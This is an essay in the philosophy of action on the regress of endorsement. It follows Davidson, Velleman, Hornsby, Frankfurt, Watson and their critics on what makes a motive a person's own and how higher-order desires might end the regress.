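# Commitment to rationality as a higher-order motive, and the regress of endorsement

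## Why being moved by a desire may not amount to acting

People usually have several desires at once, and they can judge those desires and act on the ones they have reason to act on. Some philosophers explain this by adding another motive, a commitment to rationality, such as a desire to act in accordance with reasons. They call it a higher-order motive because its object is the person's other motives and how those lead to action. This explanation raises a problem called the regress of endorsement. Suppose a desire counts as a person's own only when he endorses it, that is, approves of it as one to act on. If endorsing it takes a further desire, that desire seems to need endorsing too, and so does the one after that.

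The subject belongs to the philosophy of action, which asks how the things a person does differ from the things that merely happen to him. A man acts when he raises his arm, for example, but not when a spasm jerks it upward. The arm may move the same way in both cases, so most philosophers have looked for the difference in what came before the movement.

### The belief-desire account

Most of them start from the account in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 paper by the American philosopher Donald Davidson that opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson held that when someone flips a light switch for a reason, that person has a favourable attitude toward actions of a certain kind (wanting to turn on the light) and believes that flipping the switch is an action of that kind. He called this pair the primary reason for the action and argued that it also causes the action.

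Davidson's argument depends on the word "because". A driver who is about to turn has a good reason to raise his arm, since he ought to signal. But he may raise it for a different reason, such as to wave to somebody. He acts on his reason to signal only if he raises his arm *because* he has that reason, and Davidson challenged his opponents to say what this "because" could mean if it didn't mean ordinary causation.

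In 1963 Davidson did not count an intention as a distinct state of mind. He later gave up that view, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, it is now commonly held that intentions play a role in long-term planning and in starting and guiding movements that desires and beliefs can't play. In the current form of the account, a desire and a belief cause an intention, the intention causes a movement, and the movement is an action because it has that history, provided the causes work in the right way. Jennifer Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Alienation*, mentions a neuroscientist who intervenes between a man's trying to raise his arm and the arm's going up. The movement depends on the attempt, yet the man didn't raise his arm. Explaining what counts as "the right way" is a hard but separate problem.

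This chain does not require the person to think well of what he is doing. Davidson acknowledged that a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without ever believing, even at the moment he gives in, that it would be worth doing. If he drinks the paint, he still acts for a reason in Davidson's sense.

### The addict and the lost friend

The American philosopher David Velleman thought something was missing here, and in *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992) he used two kinds of case to show it.

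One example is an addict who injects heroin although he knows it would be better to resist. He wants the drug, believes the needle will supply it, forms the intention to inject, and carries it out, so no step is missing. But he disowns the craving, and he might well say that it drove him to the needle while he looked on.

The other is a man who ends a friendship out of resentment of his friend that he hasn't noticed. Afterwards he says that it was his resentment speaking and not he. His case differs from the accidents Davidson allowed for, as when a man who flips a switch also alerts a prowler outside without knowing it. That man's reason for flipping the switch is no reason for alerting the prowler. But the man who ended the friendship wanted to end it and believed that what he was saying would do so, and the desire and belief together caused him to say it. By the belief-desire account he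 had a reason and acted on it, yet he seems to have taken no part in ending the friendship.

Both cases are useful because they rule out different repairs. The addict knows about his craving, so awareness of a motive doesn't make it one's own. The resentful man never rejected his motive, because he didn't know he had it, so not rejecting a motive doesn't make it one's own either.

Velleman argued that because a person can apparently disown any of the attitudes that cause his behaviour, those attitudes do not "add up to the agent's being involved" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He concluded that the causal account covers defective action at best and misses what he called human action par excellence, in which the person himself takes part. Davidson admitted, when introducing his own essay on agency, that it does not contain the analysis it was mainly meant to find, of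 what makes an event somebody's action.

Still, the argument has a gap. Good and bad cases share the standard causes, so something else must make the difference, but it could be an interference in the bad cases rather than an extra ingredient in the good ones. An engine that runs badly may have water in the fuel and no part missing. Alfred Mele's reply to Velleman, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, is similar. He says that the addict does take part in what he does, but defectively. Mele added that an account of intentional action was never meant to explain the finer kinds of action, such as the self-controlled or the wholehearted. He seems right about its purpose, but someone still has to say what the defect is, and that question is nearly as hard as Velleman's.

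### Three questions about a cigarette

A milder example gives the vocabulary for asking it. A woman who gave up smoking a month ago is standing outside a bar with friends who smoke. She wants a cigarette. That is a first-order desire, a desire to do or have something. She also wants this desire not to be the one that moves her, and that is a higher-order desire, because its object is another desire. If she lights up anyway, she may feel alienated from the desire she acts on, which means that it moves her while she treats it as foreign. If instead she goes back inside because she wants to stay off cigarettes, and stands behind that desire, she identifies with it. It counts as hers and doesn't merely occur in her. (Harry Frankfurt, who made this way of talking influential in 1971, used it to tell several kinds of addict apart.)

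Suppose she lights up. We can ask three questions about this. The question of cause is what made her do it, and the answer is her craving, together with her belief that the cigarette in her hand would satisfy it. The question of ownership is which of her motives is really hers. The question of authority is which of them has a claim on her to be followed, however strong or weak it is at producing action. Philosophers often conflate these questions, and much of the trouble later on comes from mistaking an answer to one for an answer to another.

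Davidson argued that the reason which is strongest as a cause need not be the one the person thinks best. The two differ whenever someone acts against his better judgement. Velleman went further in a later reply to critics, *Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, where he wrote that being motivated and responding to something as a justification are different processes, and that Davidson had conflated them. On this view, a person can act out of a motive without acting for any reason.

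Ownership and authority are distinct, but they are harder to tell apart because endorsing a motive feels like accepting its authority. A man who fully embraces his own vindictiveness makes it as much his as any motive could be, yet he may still have no good reason to follow it. Conversely, the smoker's doctor may have given her an excellent reason to stop that does not move her, so that she has no corresponding motive she would call her own.

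### Finding the agent without adding one

Velleman's problem is mainly about ownership. He described it as the problem "of finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". A solution must also meet a causal constraint, which is that whatever distinguishes the addict from someone who acts wholeheartedly must occur in the mind and have effects there.

This rules out two quick answers. Some philosophers hold that the person himself is a cause over and above everything that happens in his mind, and that this kind of causing has no further explanation. Velleman rejected that view. The other answer, more a picture than a theory, is that someone inside the person looks over the desires and picks one. But this inner person must have motives for picking as he does, so one can ask whether *he* took part in the picking or whether his motives merely pushed him. The picture explains an agent by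 means of a smaller agent, so it doesn't answer the original question.

Velleman proposed to answer by functional role instead. The functional role of a state or process is what it does in a system, described by its causes and effects. A thermostat, for example, is whatever turns the heating on when the room gets cold and off when it gets warm, whether it is made from a strip of two metals or a chip. To treat the agent in the same way, one first lists what a person does when he acts in the full sense: he considers his motives, sides with some against others, and by doing so affects which one he acts on. Then one looks for something in the mind with those causes and effects. If the mind contains such a thing, the person's taking part consists in that thing playing this role, and there is no need to look for a further agent inside him.

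Not every mental state that influences what a person does can play the role of the agent. If a person could stand back from a desire and reject it, whatever led him to reject it would be a better candidate for that role. Velleman therefore looked for a motive that an agent cannot disown, and settled on the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

### Hornsby's objection

Hornsby thinks the search is a mistake. In her view, philosophers went wrong earlier, when they began to picture an action as the last item in a chain of states and events. Her example is David Hume, who had learned from anatomy that the will acts first on nerves and "animal spirits" and only through them on the limbs. He concluded that we have the power to move only the spirits, not our limbs. Nobody can believe this about himself. Hornsby argues that Hume reached this conclusion because he had left the human being out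 of the description and then looked for her power to act inside her skull. Adding another state to the chain only makes it longer. A state that plays the role of an agent brings "too little too late". It brings too little because agents are whole human beings, not the contents of their minds, and it comes too late because the person was already involved in everything that led up to the action.

Hornsby also objects to the way Velleman uses his cases. He accepts the standard account for the addict and the resentful man, and asks for more only where the person is wholehearted. But if the account leaves out the person, it is no better as an account of the addict. However much the addict would like to be rid of his craving, it belongs to the same human being who pushes in the needle. Hornsby's example of a force that really is foreign is anarchic hand syndrome, a rare result of brain injury in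 which a hand moves against its owner's will and no motive of the person explains what it does. Most of ordinary life also involves neither deliberation nor the expression of deep values. When someone puts on a coat, leaves the office and buys a newspaper on the way to the bus, there is nothing wrong with her agency, and nobody feels that a special state is missing.

Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, adds an argument from things people do by not moving. She targets Michael Smith's one-sentence version of the account, on which actions are bodily movements that a desire and a belief cause and rationalize. Someone who lets the telephone ring because she doesn't want an interruption does something intentionally, but there is no movement for her desire to cause. This counts against Smith's wording but has much less bearing on Velleman's question. If unnoticed resentment leads a man to let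 the telephone ring whenever his friend calls, he is in the same position as the man who spoke.

One reply open to a defender comes from Michael Bratman, whose own account adds further states to the chain. He has said that it is hard to know what it means for the agent, as distinct from psychological events and states, to play a basic role in explaining action. Hornsby answers that everyone understands what it means, as when a driver slams on the brakes and brings the car to a stop. Bratman wouldn't deny that the driver does this, but he wants to know what her doing it consists in, and Hornsby declines to take up that question. On her account, someone raises her arm intentionally when she tries to raise it, in trying exercises her capacity to raise it at will, and the arm goes up because she tries. Hornsby grants that this account is circular but thinks it is instructive. It may be, but it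 does not explain how a creature made of cells comes to have that capacity.

A defender can also deny that the state takes the person's place. Mele objected that a desire can't be the agent, because agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither, and that talk of a state playing the agent's role is at best a metaphor. Velleman's proposal looks hopeless if it identifies the agent with a desire, but as an account of what a person's participation consists in, it is no stranger than explaining how someone sees by describing what her eyes and brain do. Hornsby would reject the comparison, since she thinks that no assembly of such states and events could amount to someone's doing something. That disagreement is about naturalistic explanation in general, so the example of the addict can't settle it.

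Velleman still raises a difficulty for Hornsby. She agrees that people can be more or less alienated from what they do, and suggests that agency comes in degrees. At the top of the scale she imagines someone who reflects on herself, controls herself, responds to argument, puts her heart into what she does, and "identifies with her motivations". Velleman's cases were about the last of these. Even if we give up the search for a state that stands in for the agent, as Hornsby recommends, we may still not know what it is to identify with a motive.

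## Second-order desires and the regress they start

In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that a person identifies with a desire by wanting it to be the one that moves him to act. Gary Watson later published an objection, and the regress of endorsement is easiest to understand by following their exchange.

### The structure of a person's will

Frankfurt wanted to know what makes somebody a person, and he didn't think belonging to the human species settles it. Other animals have desires and make choices, and some even seem to deliberate. He thought they lack the ability to want their own desires to be different.

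Frankfurt used the word "desire" broadly, so that someone can want a thing without feeling anything, without knowing that he wants it, and while also wanting the opposite. Many first-order desires never lead to action. Frankfurt called the one that does move a person to act, or would move him if he acted, the person's will. The will in this sense is a desire, not a faculty that chooses among desires, and it can differ from what the person intends. A man may have a settled intention to work but go to the pub anyway because his desire to work was weaker.

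A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt pointed out that wanting to have a desire can mean two things. Suppose a doctor who treats drug addicts thinks he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he may not want to act on that desire, and he may even make sure he can't get the drug if the craving comes. A man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, by contrast, wants that desire to determine what he does. He must already have the desire, since one he lacks can't move him. Frankfurt called this second kind of wanting a second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

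Frankfurt held that having second-order volitions is essential to being a person. He called a creature that has desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton may be careful and clever enough to put off satisfying a desire, or to work out an elaborate plan for satisfying it, but he never asks which of his desires he wants to act on. Frankfurt counted very young children and all non-human animals that have desires as wantons, and he thought that adults act wantonly some of the time. He thought a creature needs reason to become aware of its own will and to form volitions about it, but that reasoning well is not enough to make it a person.

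### Three addicts

Frankfurt illustrated all this with three men who have the same physical addiction, so that each of them is bound to take the drug.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to beat it. He wants the drug and he wants to abstain, which is an ordinary conflict between first-order desires. But he also wants the desire to abstain to be the one he acts on. Frankfurt claimed that by forming this second-order volition the addict makes the desire to abstain "more truly his own" and withdraws himself from the craving. Both desires are literally his, and taking the drug satisfies one of them, but the second-order volition explains what he would mean if he complained that a force other than his own moved him. His will isn't free, because it isn't the will he wants. Velleman's addict, who looks on while his craving drives him to the needle, is also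 an unwilling addict.

The wanton addict may have the same two first-order desires, a craving for the drug and an aversion to it, perhaps from conditioning, but he has no preference about which should prevail. Whichever wins, he will be partly dissatisfied because the other goes unmet, but he hasn't lost, because he was never on either side. Frankfurt thought it misleading even to call him neutral, as that would suggest he had found both desires equally acceptable. His will isn't free either, but this is no problem for him, because there is no will he wants to have.

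Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction, and if his craving began to fade he would do what he could to renew it. His will isn't free, because the craving would move him whether he wanted it to or not. But Frankfurt held that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it. The craving moves him to act because he is addicted, but also because he wants it to, and by wanting this he has made the craving his own.

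It is less clear that the willing addict's desire to be moved by his craving does anything. If the addiction is enough to produce the action, this volition seems to have no effect, and Velleman's causal constraint was that whatever makes the difference must have effects in the mind. Frankfurt answered that the craving is overdetermined, meaning that the addiction and the volition each would be enough to cause it. The evidence that the volition is a cause is what the addict would do if his addiction weakened. That may be sufficient, but it means that when he takes the drug, he may do nothing that shows he isn't a wanton.

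### Watson's objection

Frankfurt had explained how someone takes sides among his first-order desires. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) asked why taking sides should count as the person's own doing, since a second-order volition is also a desire. If an addict's craving conflicts with his aversion, Watson thought, adding a desire for the aversion to win would merely "increase the number of contenders" without settling the conflict.

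Frankfurt could say that the craving and the second-order volition have different objects. The craving is for a drug, whereas the volition is about which desire moves the person to act. That is true, but it doesn't show that he endorses the volition. His second-order desires may conflict, and if he doesn't care which of them prevails, he is a wanton with respect to them.

Eleonore Stump (1988) gives a good example in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, although she uses it for a different purpose. She imagines a man who grew up among Southern Baptists, for whom drinking was wrong. He has since given up their religion and joined a sailing club whose members drink beer after races. He wants a beer and sees no harm in it, but he also notices some guilt, and with it an old desire to have the sort of will that refuses drink. This desire is second-order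 because its object is what he wills. Yet it is the one that is foreign to him, so a desire's place in the hierarchy doesn't tell us whether it is the man's own.

Frankfurt had seen that the hierarchy has no theoretical limit. He wrote that only common sense and perhaps "a saving fatigue" stop someone from refusing to identify with any desire until he has formed another desire about it. But he thought a person can end the series without cutting it off arbitrarily. Suppose a man wants, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If asked whether he wants to want this, he can properly insist that the question doesn't arise. His commitment is decisive and, in Frankfurt's word, "resounds" through all the higher orders. Frankfurt thought it mattered little whether we say that such a commitment implicitly generates endless confirming desires or that it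 makes questions about them pointless.

Watson thought that this reply was either lame or an admission of defeat. If a decisive commitment just means that the person refuses to go up another level, then it is arbitrary. If it means more than that, the commitment itself stops the regress, and it no longer matters that one desire has another as its object. The person could just as well commit to a course of action, and would then have no reason to go up a level.

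Watson believed that when people commit themselves to something, they usually ask what is worth doing, not which of their desires should prevail. They often settle on something they hadn't wanted before. Someone who hears about a job abroad may never have thought of leaving home. If she concludes that she ought to take it, she will come to want to go, and she will want this desire to be stronger than her homesickness. This second-order volition results from her judgement about the job. In his 1982 introduction, Watson argued that Frankfurt tried to explain identification by higher-order desires, but that identification seems to explain those desires instead.

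The story about the job fits the addict less well, because he starts with desires he already has and does have to decide whether to endorse them. But Watson's main objection doesn't depend on how people usually deliberate. Even when someone forms a desire about his desires, we still need to know why that desire represents his own point of view.

### The regress in three premises

We can state the difficulty as an argument from three premises.

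1. A motive is the agent's own only if he endorses it.
2. To endorse a motive is to have a further motive directed at it.
3. The further motive confers this standing only if it is itself the agent's own.

Premises 1 and 2 simplify Frankfurt's account, and Watson's objection adds premise 3. Cases like the lapsed Baptist's make premise 3 plausible. If his old disapproval of drinking is foreign to him, its support can hardly make an impulse to refuse the beer his own. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* gives the more troubling case of a woman who has absorbed the belief that women ought to be subordinate to men. She reflects on her life, judges it good, and approves of her own submissiveness. She has all the endorsement that premises 1 and 2 require, but we hesitate because we are unsure whether the values behind her approval are hers. Watson raised the same worry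 about the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, who might have perfectly effective second-order volitions because their rulers have arranged it.

The woman outside the bar goes back in because she wants to stay off cigarettes. Suppose this desire is her own. By premise 1, she endorses it, which by premise 2 means she has a further desire that it should move her. By premise 3, this further desire must also be her own. Premise 1 then applies to it too, so she must endorse it, which requires yet another desire of her own, and nothing in the premises stops the regress.

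Suppose the series does end, as it presumably must in a human being, and the third desire is the last. She has no desire about that one, so she hasn't endorsed it, and therefore it isn't her own. It then can't make the second desire her own, and the second can't make her wish to stay off cigarettes her own. Adding more desires wouldn't help, because the last one would still be unendorsed.

Stump, who credits David Zimmerman with the point, describes a regress with the same steps as the one above, but hers concerns whether a person's will is free rather than whether a motive is his. If someone wills something freely only when a higher-order volition supports it, and he must have willed that higher-order volition freely too, then he needs a third volition to support the second, and so on.

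The word "further" in premise 2 rules out a circle, in which two motives endorse each other and nothing higher is needed. A finite mind could contain such a pair. But if we doubted the standing of both motives, their support for each other shouldn't reassure us, because an endorsement from one doubtful motive doesn't establish the standing of another.

### Endless desires would not help

The regress may have a problem other than people running out of desires. Frankfurt's suggestion that a decisive commitment implicitly generates an endless series of confirming desires can make that seem like the only one. Suppose, then, that the woman outside the bar has an infinite mind, and that for each of her desires in the series she has another, one order higher, that endorses it.

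Call her wish to stay off cigarettes D0, the desire that endorses it D1, the one that endorses D1 D2, and so on without end. No endorsement is missing now. According to the premises, D0 is her own only if D1 is, D1 only if D2 is, and likewise all the way up. We can be generous and grant the converse as well, so that if D1 is her own, this is enough to make D0 her own. The rule for every number n is then:

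Dn is her own if and only if Dn+1 is her own.

Exactly two assignments satisfy this rule. Either every desire in the series is her own or none of them is, because if any one is hers, so are the ones directly above and below it, and so on through the whole series. Both assignments are compatible with the same desires, objects and endorsements. Even infinitely many endorsements therefore don't determine which motives are hers, which is what we wanted endorsement to do.

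On an endless street, a man asks his neighbour for ten pounds. She promises to lend it to him once she has borrowed it from the next house, and everyone further along makes the same promise. Everyone is willing to lend and there is always another house to ask, but this doesn't explain where the money could come from.

Watson came close to saying this. He remarked that someone may not care which of his second-order desires wins, and added that "the same possibility arises at each higher order". If there are infinitely many orders, there are infinitely many at which the person might not care.

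A defender could reply that ownership belongs to the series as a whole and isn't passed from one desire to another. That may be right, but it gives up premise 3, because the pattern would then confer ownership without any single motive having to be owned first. The defender would also have to explain why the pattern is enough, since Huxley's rulers, given unlimited time, could presumably instil an endless series as well as a short one.

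### Ownership and justification

There is another regress that looks much like this one and is about something else. Suppose the woman approves of her wish to stay off cigarettes because smoking would damage her health. She is using health as a standard, and we can ask why she should follow it. If she says that a long life is worth having, she has given us another standard, and we can ask the same thing about that. Either there is always a further standard or she stops at one for which she has offered no support. (Lewis Carroll described a relative of this regress for inference, in which every rule for drawing a conclusion seems to need another rule.)

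This is a regress of justification, and it concerns authority. The regress about ownership is a series of motives, each of which must exist in someone's mind to have its effect. The regress of justification is a series of standards, which could perhaps be endless without anyone having to hold infinitely many thoughts, as long as there was always a further answer to find.

Whether a desire is a person's own and whether he has a good reason to act on it are separate questions. On Frankfurt's account, the willing addict's craving is his own. But Frankfurt noted that second-order volitions are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and that a person may form them on any basis or none. So we could agree that the series stops with the willing addict's volition, and that this volition is undoubtedly his, without agreeing that he has a good reason to take the drug. A person can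 also have a good reason to act without wanting to act on it, like the smoker who is unmoved by her doctor's excellent reason to quit.

A second-order desire is "higher" than a first-order desire in that it is about that desire, but Frankfurt's readers also tend to take it to have more authority. Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, separates these two senses and treats the lack of any explanation for the authority as a problem distinct from the regress. Watson was less careful when he wrote in 1982 that higher-order desires have no special "authority" unless one identifies with them in turn. This makes it sound as if identifying with a desire were enough to give it authority.

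In one of Frankfurt's later examples, a loving father feels a sudden impulse to murder his son. The father's love is clearly his own, but the question of justification remains. Frankfurt held that the impulse gives him no reason to act on it, not even a weak one that his love outweighs. This needs explaining if all our reasons come from our desires. Regan Reitsma proposed that the father also cares about the ideal of being a loving father, and that this ideal requires him to give such impulses no weight.

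Rippon (2014), in *On the Rational Impotence of Urges*, answered that the father can also ask himself whether to be a loving father. He can't then use that ideal to dismiss the impulse, because the ideal is itself in question. If he has to weigh the ideal against his other desires, he has to weigh the impulse too. If he doesn't, it must be because what a person cares about has special authority over mere urges. But then we could say directly that urges he in no way identifies with have no weight, and the ideal adds nothing to the explanation. Rippon finds it plausible that such urges have no weight, but he leaves open why a desire's place in someone's motivation should give it authority or take it away. Without an answer, the regress of justification hasn't stopped.

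### Which premise to give up

The three premises together imply that no finite creature owns any of its motives. Anyone who thinks that people own some of their motives must therefore reject or restrict one of the premises, and we can read accounts of identification as different choices about which one.

Many philosophers reject premise 2, that endorsing a motive takes a further motive. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, observes that theorists mean different things by endorsement. Some mean a second-order desire, while others mean taking the motive to be a reason for action, or just not being alienated from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt later turned to an attitude of satisfaction, while Watson relied on a judgement that one's action makes sense in terms of one's values. Someone who thinks of rationality as a capacity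 rather than a motive can also reject premise 2. It is less clear whether Bratman, who appeals to a person's policies, can do so. A policy about one's desires looks like a further motive, so he has to explain why a policy can represent a person's standpoint when the person hasn't endorsed it, and that means denying premise 3.

*Desires and Beliefs* (2014) describes a hierarchical account that relies on the agent having no even higher-order aversion to a desire. This condition is weaker than endorsement, and it can stop the regress because the absence of an aversion isn't a motive and so doesn't need to be endorsed. But Watson was worried about the agent who has never thought about his second-order desires, and that agent has no aversion to them either.

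Theories that look at how an endorsement came about also target Premise 3. In *Disputing Autonomy*, Anderson (2008) divides hierarchical theories into structural ones, such as Frankfurt's and Bratman's, and procedural ones, such as those of Gerald Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. He treats the two as different responses to the regress. A procedural theorist can say that the subordinate woman's approval fails to make her submissiveness her own because of the process that produced it. On this view, if she had come to the same approval in a better way, it would have made her submissiveness her own, and she wouldn't have needed to approve of her approval.

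That leaves premise 1, that a motive is the agent's own only if he endorses it. One could exempt a few motives from this premise, and Velleman is looking for such an exception when he searches for a motive that nobody can disown. Stump thinks that second-order desires in general are exempt, because of where they come from. In her revision of Frankfurt's account, a person forms a second-order desire only when his intellect presents a first-order desire as good to pursue. If he then asks whether he wants this second-order desire, he can only go over the same reasoning again. He may confirm it or change his mind, but he doesn't reach a new level. So third-order desires normally collapse into second-order ones. The lapsed Baptist is her exception, because he needs a third-order desire until his old second-order desire changes to match his new view. If he went back to his old religion, he would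 stop resisting that second-order desire and wouldn't need a fourth-order one.

This shows at most that the series is short. Even a short series needs something at the top that is the person's own, and Stump proposes the intellect. She distinguishes between the parts of himself that a person identifies with by assenting to them and what he is to be identified with whether or not he assents. She puts his reasoning in the second group because he couldn't be a person without it. Since a second-order desire expresses his reasoning, it already has his acceptance.

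That does answer the regress, but Stump also allows the reasoning to be hasty, invalid or entirely unconscious. The man who ended a friendship out of resentment he hadn't noticed may well have reasoned in this sense. If so, he endorsed his resentment without knowing it, and Stump would have to count the resentment as his own.

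## Ending the regress with a decision, a value or a policy

Ending the regress of endorsement requires a state that settles which motives are a person's own and doesn't itself need endorsement. Frankfurt tried three: a decision, the absence of any interest in change, and a kind of love that a person can't help. Watson chose value judgements, and Bratman chose policies.

### Deciding to stop

In 1971 Frankfurt said little more than that a decisive commitment makes further questions pointless. Peeters notes that in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) Frankfurt admitted he had been "terribly obscure" but denied that ending the regress this way was arbitrary. He compared it to checking a sum. A person could keep rechecking her answer, but at some point she accepts it without reservation. Rostbøll (2004), in *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, explains why Frankfurt thought she doesn't stop merely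 out of boredom. She believes that no further accurate check would change her mind, so she can expect endless confirmation without doing the checks.

Suppose the woman outside the bar decides in this way that her wish to stay off cigarettes is the one to act on. Frankfurt held that this decision makes the wish fully her own, and that by making the decision she "constitutes" herself. A desire can simply happen to her, as a spasm can, but a decision is something she does. This is supposed to be why we needn't ask whether the decision is hers.

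But people can make decisions without knowing it, and Rostbøll, crediting Bratman, thinks this is the account's weakness. The man who ended a friendship out of unnoticed resentment may well have decided to end it, at some moment he can't recall, and he would disown that decision along with the resentment. The account is also circular. A decision is a mental event, and a craving can cause it. If we say that the addict himself made one decision while his craving caused another, we rely on the distinction that Velleman wanted explained.

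Holton (2009), in the lecture notes *Identification*, argues that the comparison with arithmetic doesn't fit a person who is torn between two desires. She ends her conflict by embracing one desire and treating the other as what Frankfurt called an outlaw, not by finding that the results agree, and she can do this without expecting endless confirmation. Holton also points out that deciding between desires doesn't guarantee a consistent result, because the outcome can depend on the order in which she considers them. Suppose she decides for A over B, for B over C, and for C over A, and banishes the loser each time. If she starts with A and B, C will survive, but if she starts with B and C, A will.

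A sum also has a right answer whether or not anyone keeps checking it, and each check is evidence of that answer. It is hard to say what another check on a desire would be evidence of. If it shows only that the person would approve of the desire again, then the citizens of *Brave New World* can be as confident as anyone that every further check will confirm their desires, because their rulers have arranged the later approvals too.

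Adrian Piper (1985), in *Two Conceptions of the Self*, argued that a decisive commitment is arbitrary unless the person has grounds for it. If someone stops examining themselves because they are too tired or unwilling to go on, that gives no authority to the desire at which they stop, just as refusing to consider somebody's point of view doesn't settle who was right. In *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter of a later book, Piper added that nobody can simply decide whether questions remain. If a matter is unresolved, a discerning observer will still have questions about it, whatever the person has decided.

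Suppose, then, that the person does have grounds. Piper argues that these can't be desires of any order, because we could ask why those desires should count. The grounds must therefore be something else, and the authority comes from them rather than from a second-order desire. Her example is someone whose deepest desire is to spend his evenings howling at the moon. However decisive he is, we still want to ask why, whereas hardly anyone asks why a person wants friends. Piper thinks the desire for friendship probably meets some standard of rational intelligibility that the desire to howl fails, and that we can't specify that standard with a theory that contains only desires.

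This is a good objection about authority, but it is weaker against Frankfurt's account of ownership, because someone who wholeheartedly howls at the moon every evening seems to be acting on a desire that is his own. Still, Frankfurt invited the objection by choosing an example in which a person can be right or wrong.

Piper also thought that if Frankfurt's picture were accurate, reflective people would doubt the worth of their every desire and would rarely act without reservation. Since this wasn't true of her, she concluded that the picture was false. That doesn't follow, because Frankfurt could say that people act decisively because they don't demand a justification for everything they want.

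He and Piper do disagree about how much confidence a commitment can involve. He allowed that someone who expects never to revise a commitment may be wrong, but thought she was only taking a risk, which might be justified. In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper replied that someone whose expectation has no qualification can't have considered the risk properly, because considering it means having a reservation.

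### Having no interest in change

In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt stopped relying on decisions. He now said that a person identifies with a desire when he has a higher-order desire that endorses it and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. Peeters quotes Frankfurt's definition of satisfaction as a state of the whole mind that consists only in "the absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition". It isn't a feeling of pleasure or a belief that all is well. A satisfied person may even know that he could improve his condition without giving anything up, but have no interest in doing so.

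Frankfurt defined satisfaction so thinly because of the regress. If being satisfied with one's desires meant having a favourable attitude to them, we could ask whether the person was satisfied with that attitude, and so on. But if it means only that he has no urge to change them, he doesn't have to adopt or accept anything, so there is nothing further to question. At least for the last desire in the series, this denies premise 2 of the three-premise argument, that endorsing a motive always takes a further motive.

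However, a person can lack interest in changing his desires for many reasons. Velleman objected that a depressed man may lack it because he has no interest in anything. His depression would then make his desires his own, although we usually think of depression as interfering with a person's will.

The philosopher P. S. Greenspan gives a less extreme case from her own days as a smoker. She tried several times to quit, but failed because she felt she had to smoke to make progress on a paper. In one version, she sits down to write, can't concentrate, and gives in against her earlier decision. In the other, after too many such defeats, she decides before she starts that she needs to smoke while writing. This avoids the conflict, but Greenspan doubts that it is an achievement. Unless she keeps a higher-order desire not to smoke, she has either stopped having any view on the matter or blinded herself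 to what is bad about it. She thinks it would be better to postpone quitting until her other priorities allow it. A smoker may therefore have no urge to change because she is defeated rather than satisfied.

Frankfurt had an answer of sorts. He required the absence to be reflective, meaning that the person's understanding and evaluation of his condition must be why he isn't moved to change things. But Rostbøll argues that this conflicts with the reason for introducing satisfaction. The satisfied person is supposed to avoid the regress because he needn't do anything, yet he must have evaluated himself to be distinguished from a wanton. Rostbøll can't see how anyone could do that without taking a stance. He adds that Frankfurt wrote in 1987 that he didn't see how to make room for this kind of reflection without a hierarchy. Without the evaluation, Rostbøll says, the satisfied person comes very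 close to a wanton, since he too is passive about his desires and doesn't care whether they could be better.

The satisfied person does have a second-order volition, so he resembles a wanton only with respect to his highest-order desire, but Watson's question in 1975 was about exactly that desire. Frankfurt could also say that the evaluation explains why the person has no interest in change but isn't what makes the desire his, so the evaluation doesn't need endorsing. Yet if the same lack of interest makes the desire his when it comes from an evaluation but not when it comes from exhaustion, then its origin matters and satisfaction isn't enough. Requiring an evaluation doesn't reliably exclude depression either, since a depressed man may review his life with some care and conclude that nothing in it is worth the trouble of changing.

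By his Tanner Lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) was willing to accept much of this. He said that we may consent to our desires with approval or "in weary resignation", and either way their force becomes our force. He described identification as mostly the default, so familiar that we don't notice it. Holton, too, takes Frankfurt to mean acceptance by identification, so that someone can identify with a desire he doesn't approve of or thinks trivial. On this reading, Frankfurt has also given up premise 1, that a motive is a person's own only if he endorses it.

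This makes the account more consistent, and it suits some people well. A man who has stopped trying to be less irritable and says "that's how I am" does seem to have accepted his irritability as part of himself. Addicts are a harder case, because Rostbøll suggests that Frankfurt's willing addict may have adapted his second-order volition to a craving he couldn't resist, perhaps without realising it. In his work on moral responsibility, Frankfurt had distinguished doing something only because one can't avoid it from doing something unavoidable for other reasons. But the addict's desires could be equally harmonious in both cases, so Rostbøll thinks we also have to know how the harmony arose.

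Rostbøll proposes to find out by using five conditions from the philosopher Richard Double. The addict must know his own mental states, be motivated to examine them critically, and have the intelligence to gain and use knowledge about himself and the world. He must also have the power to control his mental states, and all of this must be true of a single agent. An addict who deceived himself about why he takes the drug would fail the first condition. The conditions are sensible, but the second, which Double calls reasonability, is itself a motive, and Rostbøll doesn't ask whether the addict has to identify with it.

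In his lectures, Frankfurt rejected any requirement about how a person's character was formed. He thought people become responsible for their characters by identifying with some of their dispositions now, whether or not they caused them, whereas Aristotle held that people are responsible because they helped to form their characters. Frankfurt allowed that a series of causes outside anyone's control, or even blind chance, might produce the unity of desires that he called a free will.

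### What a person cannot bring himself to do

David Hume wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. Frankfurt agreed that this preference involves no error of logic, but said we would think anyone who had it was crazy. A sane person doesn't need to weigh the two options, and if he did, something would already be wrong with him. Frankfurt called choosing the destruction unthinkable, and he called such limits on what people are able to choose volitional necessities. A person may have the power and skill to do something, and may even believe he ought to do it, but find when the moment comes that he can't.

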